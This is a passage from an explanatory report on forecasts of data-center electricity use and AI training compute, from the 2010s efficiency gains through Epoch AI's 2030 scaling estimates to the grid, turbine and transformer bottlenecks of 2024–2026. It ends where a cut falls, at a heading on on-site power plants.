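The forecast depends almost entirely on its efficiency assumption. If electricity per exabyte fell 20 percent every year, the same 107,000 exabytes would need only about 170 TWh, less than data centers used in 2010. Traffic is also a poor measure of computing, because a server can send a film with very little calculation, while an AI model may calculate for minutes to produce a page of text.

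If traffic had grown evenly, the middle scenario would have implied about 480 TWh in 2018, more than twice the best estimate for that year. Andrae later revised the forecasts down, but the old figures still circulate out of context, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The forecasts can't be fully checked until 2030, but the IEA's 2026 projection for that year, about 1,000 TWh, is close to the forecasts' best case.

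### Why use stayed flat in the 2010s

In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) returned to counting machines, this time worldwide. As Axios reported in *Study* (2020), they found that the work done by data centers grew 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6 percent, to 205 TWh. Work therefore grew about 26 percent a year while electricity per unit of work fell about 20 percent a year, so the two trends nearly canceled out.

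Their unit of work was the compute instance, which AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) describes as a measure of the applications that servers host. It counts programs and doesn't measure how much arithmetic each one did.

One reason for the improvement was virtualization, software that lets one physical server act as several. Older servers used nearly as much power idle as busy. Suppose a server draws 200 watts when idle and 300 at full load, with power rising evenly in between. Six of these servers, each 10 percent busy, draw 1,260 watts, while one server that is 60 percent busy does the same work on 260. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) noted that the world's workloads rose sixfold while the number of servers rose only 30 percent. Newer servers also used less power when idle and did more work per watt.

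Companies also moved their computing to large cloud sites, whose operators keep servers busier and cool them more efficiently. Servers in companies' own data centers used over 60 percent of all US server electricity in 2014, but little more than 10 percent by 2023. Partly because of this shift, a smaller share of data centers' electricity went to cooling and power losses. For every unit of electricity that reached its computers, an average US data center used 2 units in total in 2006, 1.6 in 2014 and 1.4 in 2023.

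Even estimates of past electricity use are uncertain. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* lists one estimate of 350–500 TWh for the world in 2021 and another of 240–340 TWh for 2022, although use is very unlikely to have fallen between those years. The evidence for the flat trend is stronger in the United States, where the data on equipment are better, but that trend is also estimated with a model because no one collects meter readings from all data centers.

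### Why growth resumed

Some of these savings can happen only once. A company can't move the same server to the cloud twice, and no server can be more than 100 percent busy. Reducing overhead cut the electricity needed for a given amount of computing by 30 percent, from 2 units to 1.4, but eliminating the rest of the overhead would save at most another 29 percent. Tasoff reports in *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* that Masanet expected the remaining potential for savings to last several more years and warned that electricity use could rise sharply later in the 2020s.

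In the United States, data centers' electricity use had already begun to rise. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that it grew from 76 TWh in 2018 to 176 TWh in 2023, an average increase of 18 percent a year. They attribute the growth mainly to servers with AI chips, whose electricity use rose from less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023. But conventional servers' use also rose, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh in 2023, so total use would have started growing again without AI, though more slowly.

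Virtualization can save less energy in AI training, because the chips are already busy most of the time. Inference may have more room for savings. In their June update of the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that inference servers will do only 20 percent of the work they could in 2030.

Berkeley Lab had not foreseen the new growth. In 2016, its researchers projected that US data centers' electricity use would stay constant through 2020, or fall if efficiency improved further. Actual use from 2018 to 2020 was above all their scenarios. They had used the same careful counting that exposed the errors of 1999, but a count of existing types of server couldn't include the growth of a new type. They had also overestimated use in 2014, at 70 TWh instead of about 60, partly because they assumed that the power of the largest servers would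 keep rising by a fixed percentage each year. This high starting figure made their underestimate of later growth look smaller.

Skeptics of large electricity forecasts often cite Huber and Mills, whose forecast was too high. The EPA's main projection and Andrae and Edler's middle scenario for 2018 were also too high. But anyone who had concluded in 2016 that such forecasts are always exaggerated would have been badly wrong about the next seven years. One underestimate doesn't show that the current forecasts are too low, either.

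Shehabi and colleagues forecast use of 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity. Smith and colleagues put use in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier range, partly because suppliers had shipped fewer GPUs than reported. But they still expect 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of Shehabi and colleagues' range for that year, and 649 TWh in 2030.

The forecasts of chip shipments behind these figures have changed a great deal. Market analysts cut some of their shipment estimates for 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because they now expected fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. The electricity estimates also depend on assumptions about how the chips are used. When Smith and colleagues raised both the idle power and the utilization of inference servers from 20 to 30 percent, their estimate for 2030 rose by more than a fifth, to 782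 TWh.

### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency can itself increase demand. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra demand the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if it is large enough to cancel the whole saving.

Huber and Mills used an argument of this kind in 1999. They expected new digital X-ray machines to replace tens of thousands of older ones, but also to spread to many more doctors' offices. Koomey and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that internet use could replace other activities that take electricity, such as watching television.

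The size of the effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose a new chip halves both the full cost of a computation, including the hardware, and the electricity it uses. Electricity use stays the same if buyers then do twice as much computing, and rises by half if they do three times as much.

Saving electricity alone has a much weaker effect on demand. Electricity is about 7 percent of the yearly cost of an AI data center, so halving the electricity per task would make the task only 3.5 percent cheaper, which few customers would notice. But better chips can have a large effect on demand because they usually make the hardware cheaper per computation as well.

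Flat electricity use in the 2010s doesn't show how large the rebound was. Computing work grew almost exactly as fast as efficiency, which is what would have happened if cheaper computing had caused all of the growth. But people were also buying smartphones and watching more video online, and they might have done much of this even at higher prices.

The effect is easier to predict where power limits how much computing a site can do. If the site has more customers than it can serve, its owner will use more efficient chips to do more computing, and the site will draw as much power as before.

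## 2018–2024: Estimates of how far AI training could grow

How large a single training run can become depends on how much money, power and hardware one developer can bring together for a few months, so forecasts of total electricity use don't show it. In the earliest estimates, money was the first limit a developer would reach.

### When the money would run out

These estimates started from a growth rate that OpenAI published in May 2018. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated how much computation had gone into training well-known AI systems. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, usually assuming that the chips had done a third of the work they theoretically could. The two methods agreed to within 10 percent for AlexNet. Training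 computation had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months.

Most of this growth came from using more chips at once. OpenAI expected cost to limit the growth eventually, but the largest runs still used only a few million dollars' worth of hardware. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out. The calculation needs the cost of the largest experiment, the growth rate of that cost and the most that anyone would pay. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. Training computation was growing tenfold a year and the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so by Carey's reckoning the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey guessed that a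 private company would pay at most $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research in a year. From $10 million to $20 billion is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 tenfold steps:

3.3 steps × 1.1 to 1.4 years per step ≈ 3.6 to 4.6 years

Companies would therefore have to stop following the trend by early 2023. The US government could follow it until 2023 or 2024 if it paid $200 billion, which was 1 percent of national output and about the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. Carey's formula for combining the two growth rates has a small error, and correcting it makes these dates three to six months earlier. Even a new kind of chip that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by only three or four years.

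In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extended the 3.4-month doubling trend until one training run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. On that trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 should have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. Reaching US output of roughly $26 trillion would take 16 more doublings, or four and a half years, so Lohn and Musser put the date at June 2026.

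Cheaper computing would have delayed the date only slightly, to November 2026 if computation per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

The supply of chips would run out even earlier. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. By the end of 2025, a single run would need every chip in every data center for three years. That estimate of supply was much too high. Nvidia, with about 80 percent of the market, shipped only 2.64 million data center GPUs in 2022, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. But at such a growth rate, a tenfold error in the supply changes the date by less than a year.

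Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend a year's national output on a model, so they concluded that the trend would break within two or three years. They thought it might already have broken, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used less than a fifth of the computation the trend implied. They expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms than on more computing power.

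### What happened to growth and spending

The 3.4-month doubling trend broke long before spending reached Carey's private ceiling. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth of what the trend implied for that date. Training it cost about $40 million, or a five-hundredth of the ceiling.

Part of the apparent slowdown comes from the choice of models, since OpenAI had picked famous systems. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, tracks the ten models with the most training computation at any given time. In these data, annual growth slowed from 6.7-fold before 2018 to 4.2-fold afterward. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also describes slower growth since the start of the 2020s.

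The early growth was probably easier to achieve. Researchers went from two gaming cards for AlexNet to 800 graphics chips for Neural Architecture Search, a later project. Companies already owned far more chips than that for running finished models, and researchers could borrow some of them. Once the largest training runs needed tens of thousands of the newest chips, developers had to buy most of them for training.

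Even so, Lohn and Musser were wrong to expect computing power to matter much less. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had five years before. This means compute grew 4.4-fold a year, slower than the old trend but still very fast.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts only the value that chips lose during a training run, because the developer still has them afterward. It assumes that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value each year as better ones appear, and it adds the cost of electricity. This method gives a cost of $40 million for GPT-4, although the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The purchase price is a better guide to who can afford to compete, because a developer without access to a cluster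 must either raise the full sum or rent from a company that has already spent it.

Since 2016 the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation with cloud rental prices and got costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth rate. Carey's figures had implied growth of five- to eightfold a year. Costs grew more slowly than computation because each dollar bought more computation over time.

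If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4 was trained with 25 times as much computation as GPT-4, and Cottier and colleagues' assumptions imply that the price of computation had roughly halved between the two runs. Grok 4's training would therefore have cost roughly $500 million, above the trend's figure of about $300 million for mid-2025.

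These figures leave out researchers' pay and failed experiments. When Cottier and colleagues included these costs for four well-known models, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total cost and energy for 2 to 6 percent. It remained unclear whether anyone could supply enough power in time, and from 2024 the estimates dealt mainly with physical supply.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of whether training computation could keep growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page.

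The power calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had just released after training it for 72 days on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, the rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and electrical losses add another fifth. The total is about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts for the cluster. The run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times as large.

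It would not need 5,000 times as much power, for three reasons:

- Chips were improving by 28 percent a year in arithmetic per watt, which makes them about 4 times as efficient after six years.
- Developers were likely to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the arithmetic per watt.
- Runs were getting 20 percent longer each year. After six years they would last 3 times as long, or about 216 days. This saves no energy but spreads its use over more days.

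Together these reduce the power requirement by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW, or roughly 6 GW

No industrial site used close to 6 GW, and the largest aluminum smelters draw about 1 GW. Epoch AI thought that a single data center campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. The low end was close to a 960-megawatt contract that Amazon had signed with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end came from press reports about a campus Microsoft and OpenAI were planning. The data centers of Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country, together had about 5 GW.

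A developer can get around the limits of one site by training a model at several sites. The chips process data in batches and need to combine their results only after each batch, so distant sites can share the work if the connections between them are fast enough. Google had already trained a model across several data centers. Epoch AI found that the extra fiber-optic capacity would cost little compared with the chips.

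To estimate how much power such a network could have, Epoch AI started with all US data centers:

- Their capacity was about 40 GW and would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15 percent a year.
- Uses other than AI would take up about 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI.
- The best-supplied company might have 33 percent of this and use 80 percent of its share for one run, or 26 percent of the total. That comes to about 8 GW.

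The 30 GW estimate depends heavily on the growth rate. If total capacity grew 10 percent a year instead of 15, about 11 GW would be left for AI, and the largest training run could use 3 GW. At 20 percent growth, 59 GW would be left, and the largest run could use 15 GW. Epoch AI's final range, which also allows for the other uncertainties, was 2 to 45 GW.

Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow 30 to 100 percent a year, limited by the supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 16 million H100-equivalents for six months at 40 percent of their peak speed. Epoch AI's central estimate was that a single developer could have about 100 million available for training by 2030. H100s used only about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity for the relevant type of wafer in 2024, so there was also room to shift wafers from phone makers to AI chips.

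Epoch AI considered two other limits, training data and latency. Training data is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Latency is the minimum time a model needs to process each batch. Larger models take longer per batch and need more batches, so at some size a run can't finish in a reasonable time however many chips it has.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
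|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The ranges are 80 percent intervals. Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that developers would reach the limit on power first and the limit on chip production second. That order is far from certain, because the ranges for power and chip production overlap between 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

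It also depends on a cautious assumption about power. Epoch AI calculated that paying for new gas-fired plants with carbon capture would add only about 20 percent to the cost of a developer's chips, or 40 percent by 2030. But new transmission lines and grid connections take years, so Epoch AI assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. It added that power might be easier to expand than chip production if companies planned three to five years ahead.

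### How long a run can last

Without longer runs, the power requirement would triple to about 17 GW. With 100-day runs, which are closer to current practice, it would be about 12 GW.

Long runs have a drawback. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and a developer who waits can start with better ones. Suppose that the useful training a developer can do per day grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, and that each run has to use whatever was available when it started. For a fixed release date, starting a day later shortens a run of length *T* by a fraction 1/*T* but makes all the remaining days more productive at the rate *g*. The two effects balance when

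*T* = 1/*g*

If better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together raise useful training per day tenfold a year, the annual growth rate is *g* = ln 10 ≈ 2.3 and the best length for a training run is about five months. If they raise it only fourfold, the best length is almost nine months. A developer who can add chips during a run, or reuse a partly trained model, has less reason to keep runs short.

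Epoch AI assumed that training runs last two to nine months, so the 216 days in its power calculation is toward the long end of that range. Among the largest models, run lengths have been growing even faster than 20 percent a year. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that at the recent growth rate of 40 percent a year, runs would last 16 months by 2030, which is longer than makes sense. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, and that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

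A shortage of power or chips would partly correct this. If clusters grow more slowly, waiting brings less benefit and longer training runs become worthwhile again.

### One developer's share

Epoch AI based its figure of 33 percent for the best-supplied company on Google, which probably owned more AI chips than anyone else at the start of 2024. Later data on OpenAI fit this figure fairly well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If half of the world's capacity was in the United States, and nearly all of OpenAI's share was there, OpenAI had 20 to 30 percent of the US total.

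The assumption that one run could use 80 percent of a company's capacity looks much weaker, because it leaves out experiments. The figure comes from supposing that running finished models in 2030 takes as much computation as training did in 2029, and that training grows fourfold in between, which gives training four-fifths of the total. Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs for its released models. In 2025, training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of the power for AI, according to Epoch AI's summary of its work with EPRI.

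If the share were a third instead of 80 percent, the largest run would have only 3.3 GW of the expected 30 GW. A company can postpone experiments for a few months to make room for a large run, but it can't easily turn away paying customers.

But the 30 GW projection for 2030 now looks too low. The world already had about 30 GW of AI data centers at the end of 2025, and if half of that was in the United States, the country already had half the capacity projected for 2030. In 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI raised the projection to more than 50 GW. A third of a third of 50 GW is about 5.5 GW, so the two errors roughly cancel and the largest training run could still have almost the 6 GW it needs.

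### Willingness to pay

Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It argued that such spending could be rational because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even part of their work would justify investing trillions of dollars. This argument holds only if larger models can replace that much labor, which nobody could know in advance.

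At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, a 6 GW cluster would cost about $180 billion to build. Owning and operating it would cost around $43 billion a year, so a 216-day training run would cost about $25 billion. Cottier and colleagues' trend gives a similar figure of about $18 billion by early 2030.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That one-year total for all its computing is more than the 6 GW cluster would cost to own and operate. Carey's limit of $20 billion for a private experiment was reasonable for 2018 but would be a poor guide to 2030, because it was based on the research budgets of companies that did not yet earn much from AI. It is still uncertain whether a developer would put half a year's budget into one model and whether investors will keep financing the construction.

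### Later estimates

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, and measured how the leading ones had grown. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. Power demand doubled every year, and hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year.

The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 9 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues thought developers could probably find the money and the chips, since 2 million chips would be at most about a quarter of a year's production. They expected power to be the main constraint and thought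 developers would respond by training across several sites.

EPRI and Epoch AI reached 4 to 16 GW in August 2025 by dividing the growth in training computation by the growth in efficiency and in run length. With efficiency improving 33 percent a year and runs lengthening 10 percent a year, the slowest rates they considered, power has to grow almost threefold a year:

4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9

The low end of the range continues the 2.2-fold annual growth they had measured since 2018. They noted that the high end might never happen, because a limit on run length could slow the growth of training instead of making developers build larger clusters. They did not examine in detail whether anyone could supply so much power.

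The estimates of 6 GW, 9 GW and 4 to 16 GW are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Epoch AI's researchers helped produce all of them, partly from the same data. Each also assumes that past growth continues.

### The estimates against the record to late 2026

Data centers have grown faster than Pilz and colleagues' trend, under which the leading system would reach 600 megawatts in June 2026 and 1 gigawatt (GW) a year later. By May 2026, the largest site, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, had passed 1.1 GW, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites Epoch AI's tracking. That put it about a year ahead of the trend and, four years early, at the low end of Epoch AI's 2030 range for a single campus. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had become the largest AI data center by computing capacity, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's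 *Our latest work*.

The record for training runs is less clear, because developers have disclosed less about them. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the training computation of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range: four to six). Grok 4 was about three times as large as the 2024 study's trend implied for mid-2025, but a year later it was still the largest known run and the trend had caught up with it. By December 2026, a run on the trend would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4. A developer may well have completed a run that large without publishing the figure.

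A larger data center doesn't necessarily mean a larger training run. Much of any company's capacity goes to customers and experiments, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, but this is weak evidence of how much went into its largest model.

Epoch AI's forecast for chips has held up well so far. If production grows 30 to 100 percent a year and new chips get 44 percent faster each year, the combined computing power of new chips grows 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The measured rate since 2024 is about 2.5-fold. Companies complained most often about power in 2024 and 2025 and about chips in 2026, which also fits the predicted order of limits. But these shortages arrived when the largest known training run was still hundreds of times smaller than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They limited companies'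 total computing for all purposes, which the 2024 study had not set out to forecast.

The largest training run has to grow 400-fold from Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, or 3.8-fold a year counting from July 2026. Power at a single site needs to grow about 50 percent a year to go from 1.1 GW to 6 GW by mid-2030, much more slowly than it has been growing.

Getting enough chips is harder. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but its growth will eventually slow to 2.5-fold a year if chip sales stay on their current path. If the computation used in the largest training run grows 3.8-fold a year and the run doesn't take longer, the run's share of the world's AI computing power must become three to seven times as large by the end of 2030. The developer would have to take that computing power from serving its customers and running its experiments, or from other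 companies.

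## 2024–2026: Electricity supply and grid connections

Power was the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, although all US data centers used only about 5 percent of the country's electricity. Part of the problem is that a few local grids have to supply a large part of the industry. Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that data centers use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity but more than a fifth of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

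A grid also has to meet the highest demand of the year, which may last only a few hours. Suppose a region has 100 GW of power plants, an average demand of 60 GW and a peak of 95 GW. Over the year, its plants could generate far more than its customers use. But new data centers that draw 10 GW day and night would raise the peak to 105 GW, and the plants could not meet all of the demand. The region would lack enough firm capacity, meaning supply that it can count on at the peak. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science that reliable capacity at the right place and time is scarce, but total energy is not.

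PJM, the largest US grid, serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. In 2025 it could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. The industry had little recent experience with growth. Webster and Willey (2026) calculate in *Powering AI* that US electricity demand rose only 0.13 percent a year from 2010 to 2021, which gave utilities and their suppliers little reason to expand.

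### Queues, lines, transformers and turbines

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility, which studies whether its plants and lines could handle the extra load at peak demand and, if not, what it would have to build. Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Texas grid operator was tracking about 226 GW of requests from large users, up from 63 GW a year earlier. Data centers accounted for 73 percent of the requests.

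Many of these projects will never be built. An application costs little compared with a year's delay, so developers have good reason to apply in several places and build wherever they get power first. Utilities have to study the speculative requests along with the real ones, which lengthens everyone's wait. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, has about 70 GW of pending requests and waits of more than six years, according to S&P Global. New power plants also need grid connections. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) describes record queues that could hold back electricity even where the plants exist.

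Transmission lines take the longest. Estimates for a new US line start at five to ten years, and the 2024 Washington Post opinion piece *To compete with China on AI we need a lot more power* gives 10 to 20 years, including approval. A wind or solar plant takes one to five years, so it may be ready long before the line meant to carry its output.

Transformers take two to three years to obtain and gas turbines about five, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's April 2026 report. Data centers and utilities both need transformers. More than half of the small transformers on US local networks are over 33 years old, according to Webster and Willey, and utilities will have to replace them.

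Only GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, which are the most efficient gas plants because they use the turbine's waste heat to generate more power. Turbine orders jumped 70 percent in 2025, but the manufacturers are expanding existing factories and building few new ones, since a new factory could stand idle if the boom ended. Some of the orders may come from speculators. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes investors who reserved turbines between 2023 and 2025 and now charge a premium for them.

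| Item | Lead time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Data center, from empty land to first operation | under 2 years at the largest sites |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years |
| Large gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | over 6 years |
| New transmission line | 5–20 years |

A company that orders a building, chips and a grid connection on the same day can have the building finished and filled with chips several years before it has a full grid connection. Most companies avoid this by looking for sites where the grid already has spare capacity.

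### The IEA's projections

In April 2026, the IEA projected that the world's data centers would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3 percent of the world total, up from 485 TWh in 2025. It expected electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple.

These figures imply that growth in total use would slow from 17 percent in 2025 to about 14 percent a year, and growth in AI-focused use from 50 percent to about 25 percent a year. The IEA explained that shortages of power equipment and chips had made faster growth less likely in the near term, even though investment was booming. It saw more room for growth after 2030, once suppliers had expanded.

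In November 2026, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* raised the projection for 2030 slightly, to about 1,000 TWh. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the report again lowered its forecast to allow for slow grid connections and for shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment, which the IEA expected to last several years. Planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak.

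The projections are therefore partly forecasts of how fast utilities and factories will respond. Neither they nor the connection queues measure how much electricity AI companies would use if they could get it. Data centers in Texas alone have requested about 165 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA estimates the whole world has 120 GW of data centers of all kinds and will add another 120 GW by the end of the decade.

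Satellite images are better evidence of actual construction. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are finished. The IEA infers capacity from what is visible from above, so some of the 17 GW may lack servers or a full power supply. Even so, a roughly tenfold increase in two years makes it unlikely that the grid had already stopped the industry's growth.

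### Racks without power

In 2024, Fortune's *Amazon's datacenter buildout is pushing limits* quoted an internal Amazon document that listed power first among the obstacles to expansion in the Americas, ahead of zoning, water and labor. In March 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS called electricity the most binding constraint on US computing capacity in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Later that year, PC Gamer reported that Microsoft owned AI chips it could not power.

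On October 20, 2026, Business Insider reported the most detailed case, based on internal Amazon emails. In August, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had expected to receive $5 billion of server racks with Nvidia's GB300 chips, and it projected another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future. According to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026), some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but no power to run them, so finished racks went to intermediate warehouses. According to one email, at least one team had no clear way to move the incoming racks into data centers.

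Amazon replied that keeping finished hardware near where it will be installed is good practice, and denied that it lacked an overall plan. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* notes that the emails do not show that all the incoming racks were idle. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* (2026) adds that there are no public figures for how many racks are in storage or how long they stay there.

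At Epoch AI's price of $26 billion for a gigawatt of servers and network equipment, $5 billion of racks would need about 0.2 GW, less than a fifth as much as Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Another $3 billion of racks a month would add a little over 0.1 GW each month. If a lack of power delayed all $5 billion of racks for six months, Amazon would lose about $600 million to wear and capital costs. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, so it might well accept that loss to keep its place in the queue for Nvidia's chips.

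Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, gave a much larger estimate in September 2026, saying that companies had $200–300 billion of chips in storage or without power. At the same price per gigawatt, these chips would need about 8 to 12 GW, compared with about 30 GW for all AI data centers worldwide at the end of 2025. A stockpile that large would probably have led some owners to cut their orders, but in August, the month of the emails, Amazon announced plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. If each draws as much power as a GPU in a GB300 rack, which uses up to 142 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, they will need about 4 GW.

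Morgan Stanley expects US data center developers to be 32 GW short of power through 2028, or 34 percent of what they need (Singh 2026, *What are dark GPUs*). The bank compares the power that planned data centers would need with the supply it expects. Developers could close the gap by finding more power or building less, so the forecast doesn't show how much the shortage will slow them down.

Labor shortages also delay these sites. According to the Amazon emails, West Texas is so short of electricians and plumbers that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers, who would stay for two or three years.

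### What companies can afford to pay

In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Patel took a similar view in March 2026. Both arguments depend on electricity being a small share of the cost of AI.

An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000 a year. The electricity figure agrees with a 2024 estimate in Data Center Dynamics, which put the yearly power bill for 2,000 Nvidia chips in Dallas at $2 million, although half of them were A100s, an older model that draws less power. At $2 an hour, the rent comes to about $17,500 a year.

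Patel calculates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that this would rise only to $1.50 if the price of electricity doubled. The ten-cent increase is about right, because the 1,700 watts each H100 needs, including cooling, cost 10 cents an hour at Epoch AI's average utilization and electricity price.

AI companies can therefore afford power plants that no ordinary utility would choose. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks AI companies could pay as much as $3,500. The extra $2 billion per gigawatt is only about 5 percent of the data center's own $38 billion cost.

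Leaving a finished 1 GW data center without power for a month costs about $650 million in wear and capital costs, more than a full year of its electricity. A company should therefore be willing to pay double for electricity for a year if that gets the site running a month sooner.

Patel argues that there are many more alternative ways to generate electricity than to make chips. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of equipment that generates electricity from gas. Besides large turbines, these manufacturers sell converted aircraft engines, ship engines, piston engines like those in trucks, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Companies can also combine solar panels with batteries. According to Patel, each of these sources could supply tens of gigawatts, and together they could supply hundreds.

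Texas shows how quickly some supply can respond to price. The highest solar output on its main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. But solar power became less valuable because so much of it is produced during the same hours. In 2020, electricity at 1 p.m. was worth 93 percent as much as in the most expensive hour, but by 2025 it was worth only 39 percent as much. A data center that runs all night would need many batteries, or another power source, to make use of more panels.

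Patel thinks manufacturers could produce 200 GW of AI chips a year by 2030 and that power supply could keep pace, while the IEA expects data centers to add only 120 GW in total by then. Patel's case on cost is convincing, but it doesn't show how many gigawatts suppliers can deliver by a given date. Orders don't show that either, because customers can cancel them and factories can deliver late.

### Power plants on site

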